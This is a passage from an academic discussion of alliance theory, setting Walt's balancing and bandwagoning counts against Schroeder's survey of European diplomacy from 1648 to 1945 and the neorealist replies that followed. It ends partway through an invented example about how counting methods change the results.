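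Walt also found that the superpowers chose regional partners to balance each other, while the regional states cared little about the global balance and reacted mainly to threats from their neighbours. The Arab states did not unite against either superpower, although both were far stronger than any Arab state. They often resisted a neighbour by taking help from a superpower, so a decision counted as balancing against Egypt could also be a way of sheltering behind the United States.

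### Jordan's two choices

To label a decision, the coder first works out which state most threatened the government at the time, then checks whether the government allied with that state (bandwagoning) or against it (balancing). Jordan made two such decisions in two years, one labelled balancing and the other bandwagoning.

In December 1955 Britain pressed Jordan to join the Baghdad Pact. Jordan was poor, and its army depended on a British subsidy. Egyptian radio campaigned against the pact, riots broke out in Jordanian cities, and the government fell. King Hussein stayed out of the pact, dismissed the British general who commanded his army in March 1956, and in October joined a military command with Egypt and Syria. According to Slantchev's summary, Walt held that Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had used nationalist feeling to intimidate a vulnerable Jordan into accepting his leadership.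 On that account, Jordan bandwagoned by Walt's definition, because it allied with the state that threatened it.

By 1957 the Suez crisis had made Nasser the hero of the Arab world, and Egypt now looked more dangerous to its neighbours than Iraq did. That January President Eisenhower offered American aid, and troops if necessary, to Middle Eastern states facing communist aggression. In April Hussein dismissed his pro-Egyptian prime minister and accepted American money. Jordan and Saudi Arabia left Nasser's camp and formed the Kings' Alliance with Iraq. Old friendship does not explain the alliance, because the Saudi royal family had driven the Hashemites, the dynasty that ruled Jordan and Iraq, out of Mecca a generation earlier. Egypt was again the main danger, but this time Jordan allied against it, which counts as balancing.

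Both labels are open to dispute. Israeli forces were raiding Jordanian border towns in the autumn of 1956, so a coder who thought Israel the greater danger would call the joint command with Egypt balancing. The Kings' Alliance joined three monarchies against a republic whose propaganda called for the overthrow of kings, so shared ideology could also explain it. Walt's theory can account for this, since a rival ideology that undermines a ruler's legitimacy is itself a threat. But the balancing label then no longer distinguishes an alliance against a threat from one based on shared ideology.

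The help available to Jordan changed between the two decisions. In 1956 its main protector was Britain, and its reliance on Britain had brought crowds into the streets. A year later it had two Arab partners and the United States.

Ten years after that, on 30 May 1967, Hussein flew to Cairo and signed a defence pact with Nasser, whose propaganda had been attacking him shortly before. Hussein feared both Israel and what his own subjects would do if he stayed out of an Arab war. Within two weeks Jordan had lost Jerusalem's Old City and the West Bank. Walt's scheme allows the pact only one label, although Hussein signed it in response to both threats.

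### When Walt expected weak states to bandwagon

Walt named three conditions that make bandwagoning more likely:

1. The state is weak. It can add little to a defensive coalition, but it can still provoke the threatening power by joining one.
2. No allies are available. (Too much confidence in allies has a different effect, which is to encourage buck-passing.)
3. The outcome of a war seems certain. States usually balance in peacetime, to deter an aggressor, and early in a war, to defeat one. Near the end they have reason to join the winner.

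A government that bandwagons is also betting that the threatening state will treat it better afterwards. Walt therefore thought bandwagoning was more plausible when that state's intentions seemed open to change.

Most of the small states in the last section met the first condition in 1939 or 1940, and by the summer of 1940 many also met the second, which was much rarer in the Middle East. Glenn Snyder (1991) pointed out in *Alliances, balance, and stability* that Walt recognised the region had several local powers inside a world with two superpowers, and that local states preferred a superpower's support to a neighbour's. Egypt and Syria broke the Western monopoly on arms in the mid-1950s by turning to the Soviet Union, and after that almost any government with a dangerous neighbour could find a patron. Walt's results therefore come from conditions that favour balancing, and are weaker evidence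 about a system with one dominant power, where a threatened state has no equally strong outsider to call on.

Walt concluded that if states balance of their own accord, America's allies will not desert it after a defeat somewhere else, and it can safely seem slightly less reliable, since that gives allies a reason to do more for themselves. He thought the Soviet Union was in a much worse position, because it was large, close to most of its potential enemies, heavily armed for attack and committed to world revolution. He also saw support for the balancing view in the tendency of victorious coalitions to break up after a war. Austria and Prussia fell out after beating Denmark in 1864, and the United States and the Soviet Union did so after 1945.

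Walt distrusted leaders who predicted bandwagoning. Weak states gain from spreading this prediction, because a patron that fears one defection will lead to others will spend more to keep even a minor ally. In the early Cold War, a French director of the World Bank said that the communist danger had brought Europe a lot of American help, and that the scare should be kept up.

### The follow-up on Southwest Asia

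Walt's 1988 article applied the theory to Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan, using four case histories rather than a count. Walt concluded that the balance of threat explains these countries' alliances better than the balance of power or bandwagoning does. Some of the article's most useful passages are about decisions that looked like bandwagoning at the time.

Soviet troops stayed in northern Iran after the Second World War and protected two breakaway republics, one Azerbaijani and one Kurdish. In April 1946 the Iranian prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, promised the Soviet Union an oil concession, and in August he brought three members of the communist Tudeh party into his cabinet. He dismissed them in October, and in December the Iranian army retook Azerbaijan. Walt argued that the concessions had been tactical. The oil agreement needed approval from a parliament that Iran could not elect until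 the Soviet troops had left. Qavam could expect that parliament to reject the agreement, and it did.

Iran did all this with little American support. Qavam and the Shah repeatedly asked the American ambassador, George Allen, what help they could count on, and Allen could offer little more than advice to rely on the United Nations. Washington announced an arms sale on 28 October, after the communists had left the cabinet. Walt concluded that Iran had not needed a firm American promise to balance. Several historians he cites give more weight to Allen, who was privately urging the Shah and Qavam to act. The Soviet army's departure in May also mattered. Iran made concessions while the troops were there and reversed them several months after they had gone, so a researcher who coded events only up to August 1946 would probably have recorded bandwagoning.

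Walt read Turkey's late turn to the Allies at the end of the Second World War as an attempt to gain British and American support against the Soviet Union, although it looks like a state joining the winner. The Soviet Union had by then replaced Germany as Turkey's chief danger. Later events support his reading. In 1946 the Soviet Union proposed joint control of the Turkish Straits, which would have allowed it bases there, and Turkey answered that it would fight alone if it had to. It then sent troops to Korea and joined NATO in 1952.

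Pakistan allied with the United States in the 1950s, mostly to get help against India. After China defeated India in 1962, India received American and Soviet arms, and Pakistan drew closer to China. Pakistan's president, Mohammed Ayub Khan, reasoned that if the country could not have normal relations with all three of its big neighbours, it should have an understanding with two. Pakistan was balancing against a nearby threat, not against either superpower.

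India is a less clear case. It stayed non-aligned through the 1950s and took arms from both superpowers after the Chinese attack. It had received Soviet arms worth $130 million by May 1964 and American arms worth $92 million by 1965. Jawaharlal Nehru, later India's first prime minister, had relied on other countries to do the balancing. He wrote in 1931 that the other powers would combine against any country that tried to take Britain's place in India, and he thought this "mutual rivalry would itself be the surest guarantee against an attack."

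Walt treated the Iranian revolution of 1979 as an exception that ideology and domestic politics could explain. He expected the new government's fervour to fade and the nearby Soviet Union to push Iran back towards at least friendly relations with the United States. This had not happened by the time the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Among states closer to the United States, he named Cuba and Nicaragua as having balanced against it by aligning with each other and with Moscow. He also mentioned the Arbenz government of Guatemala, which bought Soviet-bloc weapons while Washington was trying to overthrow it. Arbenz fell in 1954, which illustrates the risk that Walt's first condition describes.

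### Snyder's criticisms

Glenn Snyder, a leading theorist of alliances, thought that Walt had exaggerated the difference between balancing power and balancing threat. He checked four standard books on the balance of power and found that writers who spoke of balancing against power alone sometimes added that a powerful state might become aggressive. Snyder also disliked Walt's definition of an imbalance of threat, in which the most threatening coalition is much more dangerous than the next. "Dangerous" is an odd word for a defender, and it mixes up the ability to fight with the will to fight. Jordan in 1957, for example, needed to know whether its friends would support it, and it could not have learned this from a measure of how dangerous they were.

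Snyder also argued that states do not face a simple choice between balancing and bandwagoning. Walt had already partly conceded this in 1988, when he wrote that balancing "does not require unremitting hostility" to the threatening state, and that a government does best to align with one side and stay on cordial terms with the other. He also restated his question as whether states tend more to balance or to bandwagon. Both changes make the theory more realistic, but allying with one side while staying friendly with the other is close to hedging, which Walt's count did not include as a category.

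Snyder thought that the 1930s counted against Walt, although he allowed that the decade was hardly typical. Walt himself had cited the Nazi-Soviet pact and the alignment of several East European states with Germany as bandwagoning. According to Schweller, the political scientist Robert Kaufman argued that Hitler's Germany should have been an easy case for the theory because the danger was so plain, yet Britain and France balanced slowly and appeased. Walt replied that Hitler's intentions were ambiguous until the Munich agreement of 1938 and that the democracies responded vigorously from March 1939. Schweller found this convincing. The reply fits Britain and France well, but it fits the smaller states of Europe much less well, since nearly all of them declared themselves neutral in September 1939, when Germany's intentions were no longer in doubt.

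### Domestic motives in Egypt

A government under threat can arm itself or find an ally, and its choice may depend on politics at home. Barnett and Levy (1991), in *Domestic sources of alliances and alignments*, examined that choice in Egypt from 1962 to 1973. Higher taxes and wider conscription can reduce a ruler's support, and a larger army may become a danger to the ruler. Accepting an ally's weapons and loans reduces the country's independence, but the government doesn't have to take those resources from its own people. Barnett and Levy concluded that economic and political limits at home shaped Egypt's choice between mobilising its own resources and seeking allies, and found that its alliances supplied resources against domestic as well as foreign threats.

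Egypt's alignment with the Soviet Union fits this account quite well. After Britain and France attacked the Suez Canal zone in 1956, Soviet officials told Nasser that they would mobilise only world opinion for Egypt. In those years Egypt gained mainly arms and credit from the relationship, not protection. Its net foreign borrowing fell from 83 million Egyptian pounds in 1963–64 to 57 million in 1966–67, so money was already getting tighter before Israel destroyed much of the Egyptian air force and army in June 1967. Egypt then relied far more heavily on Soviet support.

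Walt had tested a related idea, that states choose allies to get economic or military aid, and found little support for it. Schweller counted this as an answer to Barnett and Levy, but it addresses only part of their argument. Walt tested whether aid creates an alliance between states that have no common enemy, while Barnett and Levy asked why a government that does have an enemy would prefer an ally to a bigger army of its own. Both findings can be true. In an example from Walt's own article on Southwest Asia, American military aid helped Pakistan against India and also helped its ruling elite keep control over rival ethnic groups.

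Counting domestic threats, such as rebels and plotters, can raise the share of decisions classed as balancing. Steven David's idea of omnibalancing includes threats to a leader from inside the country. He denied that Egypt's move to the American side in the 1970s was bandwagoning, because Egypt had not appeased its principal threat. If domestic threats are included, however, the count is weaker evidence on whether states resist stronger states, because some of the balancing is against a government's own citizens.

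### Ideology and the conflict with Israel

A 2004 statistical analysis challenged Walt's finding that ideology had only a modest effect. It used two sets of event data, covering 1948 to 1978 and 1966 to 1993, which record what governments do and say to each other and classify each act as friendly or hostile. It then used factor analysis, which finds common patterns in many variables, to identify which countries' relations moved together. The study found that relations among Israel's main adversaries were more harmonious than Walt's account of Arab rivalries suggests. Into the 1970s, those rivalries never fully outweighed the common front against Israel, but by the end of the decade the pattern was much less orderly. The study attributed the earlier unity to Arab nationalism, which limited what an Arab leader could be seen to do about Israel.

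This is good evidence that a list of alliances misses part of the region's politics. A government could break its pact with Egypt and still treat Israel as the common enemy, and event data record both. It is harder to infer that ideology caused this unity. Walt's theory also predicts that states sharing a dangerous neighbour will be hostile to it and friendlier to one another, and Egypt, Syria and Jordan all bordered Israel. Event data also include speeches, and a government could denounce Israel without committing itself to act. In Slantchev's summary of Walt's history, the Arab states formed their first effective alliance against Israel only in 1973, after Nasser had died and Egypt had stopped trying to dominate its partners.

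Egypt's peace treaty with Israel in 1979 can support either side. The other Arab states suspended Egypt from the Arab League, and even Jordan and Saudi Arabia, both close to the United States, opposed the treaty. They may have been punishing a breach of Arab solidarity, as the ideological account implies. But they had also just lost the strongest army on their side, which was reason enough for alarm even without ideology.

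## Schroeder's survey of European diplomacy, 1648 to 1945, and the replies to it

In *Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory* (1994), Paul Schroeder, a diplomatic historian at the University of Illinois, surveyed the European states system from 1648 to 1945 and concluded that balancing had been rarer than hiding, transcending and bandwagoning. He argued that the claim about balancing fails in the setting where it should hold best. Walt had tested it in the Middle East, where a threatened government could usually call on a superpower. Waltz's theory draws mainly on the European system, whose great powers had no such protector.

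### A survey rather than a count

Schroeder had already written about the theory from a historian's point of view in *The neo-realist theory of international politics* (1991). In 1994 he mainly disputed Waltz's claim that anarchy forces states into self-help. He took self-help to mean using a state's own power and that of other states to deter or coerce an opponent, so balancing was its main form. Vasquez (1997), in *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs*, quotes his verdict on the idea that most states met serious threats this way: "In the majority of instances this just did not happen."

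Schroeder described how governments behaved in well-known wars and crises, and his "majority" is not based on a count. He did not list every threat in the period, give a rule for deciding when a state had balanced, or report totals. Unlike Walt's list of alliances, his method includes governments that did nothing or tried to buy off the aggressor first, but it does not show whether balancing made up a tenth of the responses or four-tenths. Schroeder later said that none of the historians who wrote to him about the article had criticised its historical interpretations, though he allowed that they could have.

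### The wars of Louis XIV

Louis XIV, who ruled France in person from 1661 to 1715, is the standard early example of a king whom Europe united to stop. Schroeder thought that most states had not balanced against seventeenth-century France, because they knew they "could not fight on equal terms with a single great power". *History vs. Neo-realism* (Elman, Elman and Schroeder, 1995), an exchange of letters about his article, lists many of his cases. The Dutch negotiated with France for a share of the Spanish Netherlands, roughly modern Belgium. The Austrian Habsburgs were more interested in expanding south-east into Ottoman territory. Even William III, who led the coalition of 1689 as king of England and head of the Dutch state, later agreed with Louis to divide the Spanish king's inheritance.

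Some states went further and helped Louis. When he attacked the Dutch in 1672, England, Cologne and Münster fought on his side, and Sweden took French money to keep German princes from helping the Dutch. By the end of 1674 England had left the war, and Spain, the emperor and several German states were fighting France. This coalition formed only after the French army had overrun much of the Dutch Republic.

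The later wars fit Schroeder's argument less well. The Grand Alliances of 1689 and 1701 were large, and each fought France for years. Schroeder objected that England had other motives than balancing. In 1689 William had just taken the English throne from James II, and Louis was helping James to recover it, so the new regime was fighting for its own survival. He thought England fought the war that began in 1701 for colonies and trade. A historian who classifies states by what they did will count England as balancing in both wars. Schroeder's estimate of balancing is low partly because he also requires a balancing motive.

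The profit motive is easier to see in northern Europe. After Peter the Great of Russia destroyed the main Swedish army at Poltava in 1709, Sweden's neighbours joined or rejoined the war on Russia's side. Schroeder held that they mainly wanted their share of the Swedish empire, even though Russia was replacing Sweden as the strongest power in the region.

### The German crisis of 1785

The Holy Roman Empire contained hundreds of territories, most far too small to defend themselves. In 1785 Emperor Joseph II, who also ruled Austria, was trying to exchange the Austrian Netherlands for Bavaria. The exchange would have made Austria dominant in southern Germany, and other princes feared for their lands and rights. Schroeder used the crisis to show that states facing the same threat at the same time could choose quite different strategies.

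- The elector of Bavaria was willing to make the exchange. His heir refused and turned to Prussia.
- Prussia balanced. In July 1785 Frederick the Great formed a League of Princes with Hanover and Saxony, and more than a dozen other rulers later joined.
- Some of the smaller princes tried to transcend the problem. They appealed to imperial law and had been planning a union of their own, independent of both Austria and Prussia.
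- Many rulers joined neither side.

Joseph gave up the exchange. The case is more useful than most because everyone faced the same threat at the same time and in the same legal setting, so these factors cannot explain why the responses differed. Differences in strength explain a good deal of the variation. Prussia had an army that could fight Austria's, but the small princes could not stop either power by force, so they turned to law.

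The small princes' plan for an independent union also ended up inside a league led by Prussia, which had seized Silesia from Austria in 1740 and was not a harmless protector. A prince who joined the league was both balancing against Austria and seeking shelter with Prussia. Schroeder complained that definitions based on threat blur such categories.

### The French wars, 1792 to 1814

Revolutionary France went to war with Austria in April 1792, and Prussia joined Austria. Britain, the Dutch Republic and Spain were fighting France by the spring of 1793. The wars continued, with short breaks, until Napoleon abdicated in April 1814.

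| Years | Prussia | Austria | Russia | Spain | Smaller German states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1792–95 | Fought; made peace in April 1795 | Fought | Stayed out | Fought from 1793; made peace in July 1795 | Most fought as members of the Empire from 1793 |
| 1796–98 | Neutral | Fought until 1797 | Stayed out until late 1798 | Allied with France from August 1796 | The north was neutral under Prussian protection; southern states made truces with France |
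| 1799–1802 | Neutral | Fought; made peace in February 1801 | Fought in 1799, then withdrew | Allied with France | The north stayed neutral; Bavaria and Württemberg fought beside Austria |
| 1803–05 | Neutral; signed an alliance with France in December 1805 | Fought from September to December 1805 | Fought from autumn 1805 | Fought Britain beside France from late 1804 | Bavaria, Württemberg and Baden sided with France |
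| 1806–07 | Fought from October 1806; made peace in July 1807 | Neutral | Fought until July 1807, then allied with France | Allied with France | Most joined Napoleon's Confederation of the Rhine |
| 1808–09 | Stayed out | Fought from April to October 1809 | Allied with France | Rose against France in May 1808 | Fought beside France |
| 1810–12 | Allied with France in 1812 | Allied with France in 1812 | Moved away from France; fought from June 1812 | Fought | Fought beside France |
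| 1813–14 | Fought from March 1813 | Fought from August 1813 | Fought | Fought | Bavaria changed sides in October 1813, and most others followed |

Austria, Prussia and Russia did not all fight France at the same time until August 1813, more than twenty-one years after the fighting began. By then, each had been France's ally for a time. Schroeder concluded that states mainly responded to Napoleon by hiding or bandwagoning, and that those that did resist "resisted because France kept on attacking them". Vasquez adds that balancing should have been clearer here than in any other European case.

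That last remark is too strong. Austria began the campaigns of 1805 and 1809 by marching into Bavaria, France's ally, and Prussia sent Napoleon an ultimatum in 1806. Both governments had good reason to fear a later French attack, but they chose when to fight.

### Defeat or choice

In *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing* (2001), the political scientist Daniel Whiteneck rejects Schroeder's reading. He argues that the continental states fought, lost and accepted Napoleon's terms, rather than choosing to side with France. In the winter of 1800, French troops were forty miles from Vienna when Austria accepted an armistice. Russia made peace in 1807 after its defeat at Friedland, when its army needed time to recover. Spain, according to Whiteneck, had to join France or be destroyed. Historians have made similar objections. H. M. Scott wrote that after defeats on this scale further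 resistance was "all but impossible", and Charles Ingrao blamed the failure of the first coalition on new French methods of war, which its members met with the methods of 1763.

Austria is the best evidence for this argument. It made peace in 1797, 1801, 1805 and 1809, each time after heavy defeats, and it went back to war four times. Counting each treaty as a decision to bandwagon would give a poor picture of Austrian policy, because a defeated state that gives in has shown only that it can't resist for the moment, not that it prefers not to.

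Prussia is much harder to fit into Whiteneck's account. He says it left the first coalition after serious losses and needed time to rebuild an outdated army. But its army was still intact when Prussia left in 1795, and the government wanted troops in the east, where Prussia, Russia and Austria were dividing up what was left of Poland. Prussia then stayed neutral for more than ten years, while Austria fought two more wars. In November 1805 Prussia promised to join the coalition if Napoleon refused its terms. The Prussian envoy reached Napoleon but had not delivered an ultimatum when the French won at Austerlitz on 2 December. Thirteen days later he signed an alliance with France that gave Prussia Hanover, which belonged to the king of Britain.

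Bavaria signed an alliance with France in August 1805, before that year's fighting started, partly because it feared Austria. The treaty therefore came before the Austrian defeat that, in Whiteneck's account, brought Bavaria, Baden and Württemberg under French control. After France won, Bavaria's elector became a king and received the Tyrol from Austria. Russia also gained from its alliance with Napoleon, who encouraged it to attack Sweden in 1808. By the end of 1809, Finland belonged to Russia.

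States' responses differed roughly by size and position. Austria and Russia usually fought until they lost. The southern German states lay between France and Austria and sided with whichever looked more likely to win and offered more land. Prussia was strong enough to have made a difference in 1799 or 1805 but chose to stay out.

### Threats, rewards and British leadership

In *Balancing, Stability, and War* (1996), the political scientists Richard Rosecrance and Chih-Cheng Lo treated the lack of balancing against France as a puzzle, because all the conditions that theorists expect to encourage balancing were present. By their reckoning, France's opponents together had far more ships, soldiers and industry, the danger was obvious, and the military technology of the time favoured defenders.

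Rosecrance and Lo base their explanation on a stag hunt, a game in which several hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. They added the aggressor as a player. France could offer a state a reward for staying out of a coalition or threaten to punish it for joining. Each French victory made the next threat more believable, and a frightened state would take the reward as a tolerable way out. Prussia's acceptance of Hanover after Austerlitz fits this explanation well.

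Whiteneck sets out a version of this game, then adds a coalition leader, Britain. The table shows how a continental state ranks the four possible results, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| The state's choice | France offers a reward, no British leadership | France threatens, no British leadership | France offers a reward, with British leadership | France threatens, with British leadership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
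| Stay out | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Join the coalition | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

France ranks the outcomes the same way in both versions, and threatening is its better choice whatever the other state does. The result therefore depends on how the threatened state responds. Without British leadership, that state prefers staying out (2) to joining (1). With British money, ships and troops, joining becomes its best outcome (4), so it fights.

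The model produces balancing because Whiteneck raises one number from 1 to 4. A 4 means a state would rather fight France beside Britain than stay at peace and collect a reward. That may have been true of Austria in some years, but the game can't show it, and the historical evidence is mixed. Prussia went to war with France in October 1806 while it was still formally at war with Britain over Hanover. In 1812, while Britain had a large army fighting in Spain, Austria and Prussia both sent troops to help Napoleon invade Russia. British leadership was therefore not needed to bring a state into the war, and it was not enough to keep one from joining France.

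Money alone did not hold the coalitions together either. Whiteneck puts British subsidies at £9.5 million for 1793 to 1802 and £23.25 million for 1803 to 1812, yet three coalitions collapsed in the second period. Britain's persistence probably mattered more. Britain fought France for almost all of these years, so a state that had made peace could expect to have a rich ally when it was ready to fight again.

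Whiteneck also thinks European states were really bandwagoning with Britain. Britain had spent the fifty years before the wars building a network of trade agreements, whose members accounted for 54 per cent of world trade by 1786. On this view, European states had good economic reasons to prefer British leadership, and their treaties with France were temporary departures from it. He supports this with the number of years each state spent at war with France: 22 for Britain, 13½ for Russia, 13 for Austria, 10 for Spain and 8 for Prussia. Based on the dates of declarations and treaties, the totals are about seven for Russia, nine for Austria, eight for Spain and five for Prussia. Counting part-years as whole years would explain most of the difference. On the lower figures, Russia and Prussia were at peace with France, or allied with it, for well over half the period.

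### Why the coalition held from 1813

In 1812 Napoleon lost most of an army of more than half a million men in Russia. Resistance became much less dangerous, but other states did not all join the war against him at once. The commander of the Prussian troops in Napoleon's service made a truce with the Russians in December without his king's permission, and Prussia allied with Russia only in February 1813, when Russian armies were close enough to help. Austria first offered to mediate, and joined the war in August after Napoleon would not accept its terms.

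Austria joined the allies before they were clearly winning. Napoleon had raised a new army and had beaten the Russians and Prussians twice in May. He beat the allies again at Dresden two weeks after Austria declared war. Bavaria looks more opportunistic. It changed sides on 8 October, as the allied armies were closing in on Napoleon at Leipzig, in return for a promise that it would keep its independence.

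The allies had also learned from the earlier failures. Their commanders agreed to retreat when Napoleon himself advanced and to attack his marshals instead, so that he could not destroy one army while the others looked on. British treaties with Russia and Prussia in June 1813 combined subsidies with a promise not to make a separate peace. In March 1814 Britain, Austria, Russia and Prussia each agreed to keep 150,000 men in the field until France accepted their terms, and Britain promised another £5 million.

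Napoleon's own choices then kept the allies united. In November 1813 they were still prepared to leave him on the throne of a large France, but he delayed his answer until the offer lapsed. A less ambitious emperor could probably have split the coalition with a reasonable peace, as France had done in 1795. The great powers thus united against a dominant state that had just suffered a huge defeat and still refused to compromise.

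### The century after Napoleon and the two world wars

Schroeder found long periods after 1815 when predominant states faced no opposing coalition. Russia was the strongest land power in eastern Europe, and Britain led the world in trade, industry and naval strength. Germany did not balance against Britain after 1860 because it was more worried about Russia. Britain and France fought Russia in the Crimean War of 1853 to 1856, but Schroeder denied that they were resisting a real bid for hegemony.

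He also rejected the usual description of the years before 1914, in which Germany bids for mastery and the other powers balance against it. He thought it explained little about how each side tried to make itself safe. Many historians, for example, read Britain's 1907 agreement with Russia as a step towards containing Germany. But the agreement settled disputes over Persia, Afghanistan and Tibet, and Russia was the power best placed to threaten British India. Whether a researcher calls it balancing against Germany or accommodating Russia will depend on which power they think Britain feared more. Even in August 1914, Vasquez notes, the British cabinet was split over going to war until Germany violated Belgian neutrality.

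As evidence from the 1930s, Schroeder noted that Britain and France were slow to respond to Hitler and that most smaller states stayed neutral or accommodated him. The Soviet Union was the largest state to reach an understanding with Hitler, and it took eastern Poland under the pact of August 1939.

Schroeder remarked that Napoleon's enemies fought because France attacked them, and Vasquez suggests that the same is true of the powers that resisted Germany and Japan. It is true of the Soviet Union, which Germany invaded in 1941, and of the United States, which Japan attacked later that year. But Britain and France declared war on Germany in 1939, before it had attacked either of them, so they did balance, though late.

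### Whether hiding and bandwagoning fit neorealism

Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman, political scientists then at Columbia University, accepted Schroeder's main finding that "in the aggregate, states do not balance". They called it important and said it contradicted one of Waltz's predictions, but argued that it did little damage to neorealism as a whole.

The Elmans treat neorealism as a family of theories with shared assumptions. These include anarchy, the wish to survive, and the idea that a state chooses the policy that seems to promise more gain than loss, judging mainly by the dangers outside its borders. A weak state that hides because it would lose a war is making such a choice, and so is a state that joins a conqueror for a share of the land. The Elmans argue that the governments Schroeder describes responded sensibly to their circumstances in 1785, in the Napoleonic wars and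 before 1939, and that "no evidence could be more compatible" with neorealism.

They add that Robert Gilpin, a well-known realist, never expected much balancing. His *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) described international history as a series of hegemonies. He argued that secondary states seldom challenge the leader because they expect to fail, and that they wait until they would gain more from a challenge than they would lose. French dominance under Napoleon and British dominance after 1815 both fit this account.

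The Elmans also defended Waltz himself, who expected balancing to go wrong when there are several great powers. Some states pass the buck, leaving others to do the balancing, as in the 1930s. Others let a reckless ally drag them into war because they can't do without that ally, which theorists call chain-ganging and often see in 1914. His theory therefore predicts failures like those before the world wars. But the Elmans admitted that Waltz thought states would tend to balance overall, and that Schroeder's evidence was a problem for this. They wanted to keep the theory until someone produced a better one, and meanwhile to work out the conditions under which it applies.

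Schroeder's reply was short and annoyed. He wrote that the Elmans had saved neorealism by claiming every tenable position for it. They had said the approach would be undermined by evidence that states cared about others' security as much as their own, or chose policies that did them more harm than good. Schroeder answered that no such states could exist, because looking after oneself is part of what it means to be a state in a system of states. Assuming that states do so therefore adds no information about history. He compared the theory to "the night in which all cows are black" and said he would not discuss neorealism again, at least in that journal.

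He exaggerated slightly. The Elmans also said that neorealism would be in trouble if domestic politics or leaders' mistakes usually drove foreign policy. That can happen, and they accepted England's entry into the war of 1689 as one example, so their version does exclude something. But it allows weaker states to balance, hide, transcend or bandwagon, so it doesn't predict whether they will unite. Waltz and Gilpin are both called neorealists, but Waltz expects resistance, while Gilpin expects most states to put up with a hegemon until it weakens. Someone who wants a forecast has to choose between them.

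The two sides also disagreed about roles. Waltz thought that states in anarchy all have to perform much the same tasks. Schroeder argued that many had survived by specialising, small states as neutrals or buffers and Britain at times as the holder of the balance. The Elmans replied that a state's role reflects how much power it has. That is largely true of which role a state chooses, but Schroeder's point still matters for a weak state, because a buffer can survive by being useful to stronger neighbours without adding anything to a coalition.

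### Vasquez's charge of degeneration

John Vasquez, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, thought the Elmans' defence was typical of what had gone wrong in research on balancing. He took his standard from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who accepted that scientists can rescue any theory from awkward evidence by adjusting it. Lakatos called a research programme progressive if the revised theory makes new predictions that prove correct, and degenerating if each revision only explains away the latest bad result.

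Vasquez applied this to the work that followed Waltz:

- Waltz predicted that states would balance against power.
- Walt found that they balanced against threat, and called this a refinement.
- Schweller found that they often bandwagoned for gain, and called this a return to an older realism.
- Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder explained cases in which states failed to balance by adding buck-passing and chain-ganging.

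Any of these results could then count as support for some form of realism. Vasquez compared this to a bet on the terms "Heads, I win; tails, you lose." He objected to the combined effect of many reasonable revisions and did not accuse anyone of bad scholarship. He thought realists should at least admit that states do not balance as regularly as Waltz had assumed. A more radical reader might doubt the whole realist view of world politics.

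The charge works better against realism as a whole than against individual realist theories. Walt and Schweller disagree, and evidence could show either to be wrong, as Vasquez accepted. Walt's revision also added something new, and he later applied it to countries outside his original study, so it is unfair to say that he only relabelled his results. Vasquez was less demanding of evidence that supported his own side. He called Schroeder's findings on Europe devastating, although they came from a survey with no stated rule for choosing or classifying cases.

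His criticism is strongest on buck-passing. Waltz regarded nearly all of European history before 1945 as a time of several great powers. If failures to balance are normal in such systems, three centuries of them cannot count against the theory. With only two great powers, neither has another great power to ally with, so each has to rely mainly on its own arms. That leaves very few periods in which a failure to form an alliance could count as evidence against the theory.

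### Waltz's answer

Waltz replied to Vasquez in 1997 that the ultimate test of a good theory is whether it explains, and that prediction comes second. He argued that facts do not simply refute theories, because scholars need theories to decide what the facts are. They have to work back and forth between a theory's implications and an uncertain reality, and test results are always open to question. He also objected to Vasquez treating all realists as one camp.

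Schroeder complained that neorealism gets states' motives wrong. The Elmans replied by citing Waltz, who wrote in 1979 that a theory "always remains distinct from" the world it explains. Waltz treats the motives as simplifying assumptions, which do not have to describe real governments accurately.

This is a fair answer to criticism of the assumptions, but Schroeder's main finding was about behaviour. Waltz could still invoke his distinction between international outcomes and individual decisions. The defeats of France and Germany fit his claim that balances keep forming. The long predominance of Britain and Russia after 1815 counts against it, unless neither was strong enough to be a hegemon.

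### Order rather than frequency

By 2010 Schroeder put less weight on how often states balanced and more on a different objection to neorealism, that competition for power could not by itself give states the order they needed to be safe. He allowed that neorealism seems to describe the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries well, since ambitious rulers sought safety in more power and weaker states tried to survive by hiding from them, joining them or combining against them. A theorist could therefore accept all of Schroeder's cases and still believe that power politics explained the period.

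Nenashi (2016), in *Paul W. Schroeder's International History*, traces the larger change in Schroeder's thinking, from the balance of power to what he called shared hegemony. In Schroeder's view, eighteenth-century balancing often came at the expense of weaker states. Poland is the clearest example. Russia, Prussia and Austria kept a balance among themselves by dividing it in three stages between 1772 and 1795, each demanding enough land to match the others' gains, until no Polish state remained.

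Schroeder thought the settlement of 1815 worked better because the victors changed the rules. Britain and Russia, the strongest powers, each dominated their own sphere, but both accepted limits and dealt with disputes through treaties and conferences. No two great powers fought each other again until 1854. Most of the smaller German states that had survived Napoleon belonged to a confederation whose members promised to defend one another, and they kept their independence until 1866, when Prussia annexed several of them.

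## How studies count, and why their counts disagree

Walt and Schroeder studied different places and periods, but they would probably have reached different figures even from the same cases. To count how often states balance, a researcher must first decide which behaviour qualifies, whether to count alliances, decisions, years or wars, which states to include, and how to establish why a government acted as it did. Few researchers have made these choices explicit. Levy and Thompson (2002), in *Hegemonic Threats and Great Power Balancing in Europe, 1494/5-2000*, complained that researchers had rarely, if ever, systematically tested the claim that states balance against concentrations of power.

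### One invented record

Suppose that one state becomes strong enough to dominate twenty others and that, to use invented numbers, six of them balance, two bandwagon, ten hide and two transcend. A researcher who counts only the eight states that took a side will find that 75 per cent balanced, while one who counts all twenty will find that 30 per cent did. The first can accurately report that states usually balance, and the second that they usually do something else.

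The studies use different denominators, so their percentages measure different things. The 75 per cent describes which side states choose if they choose one, as do Walt's totals of 36 alliances and 86 decisions to join them. The 30 per cent describes how often a state facing a dominant power resists it, which was the subject of Schroeder's survey. Walt found that balancing is more common than bandwagoning, and Schroeder found that hiding is more common than balancing. These findings can therefore both be true of the same period, and here they both are.

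Some further invented details produce more percentages:

- Four of the twenty states are great powers. Three of them balance and one hides.
- The danger lasts ten years. The six balancers hide for the first eight and then form a single coalition for the last two.
- The two bandwagoners side with the dominant state from the start, by separate treaties. It was not threatening either of them, and they wanted land.
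- Two of the six balancers also joined their coalition mainly for land.

| What the researcher counts | Balancing | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
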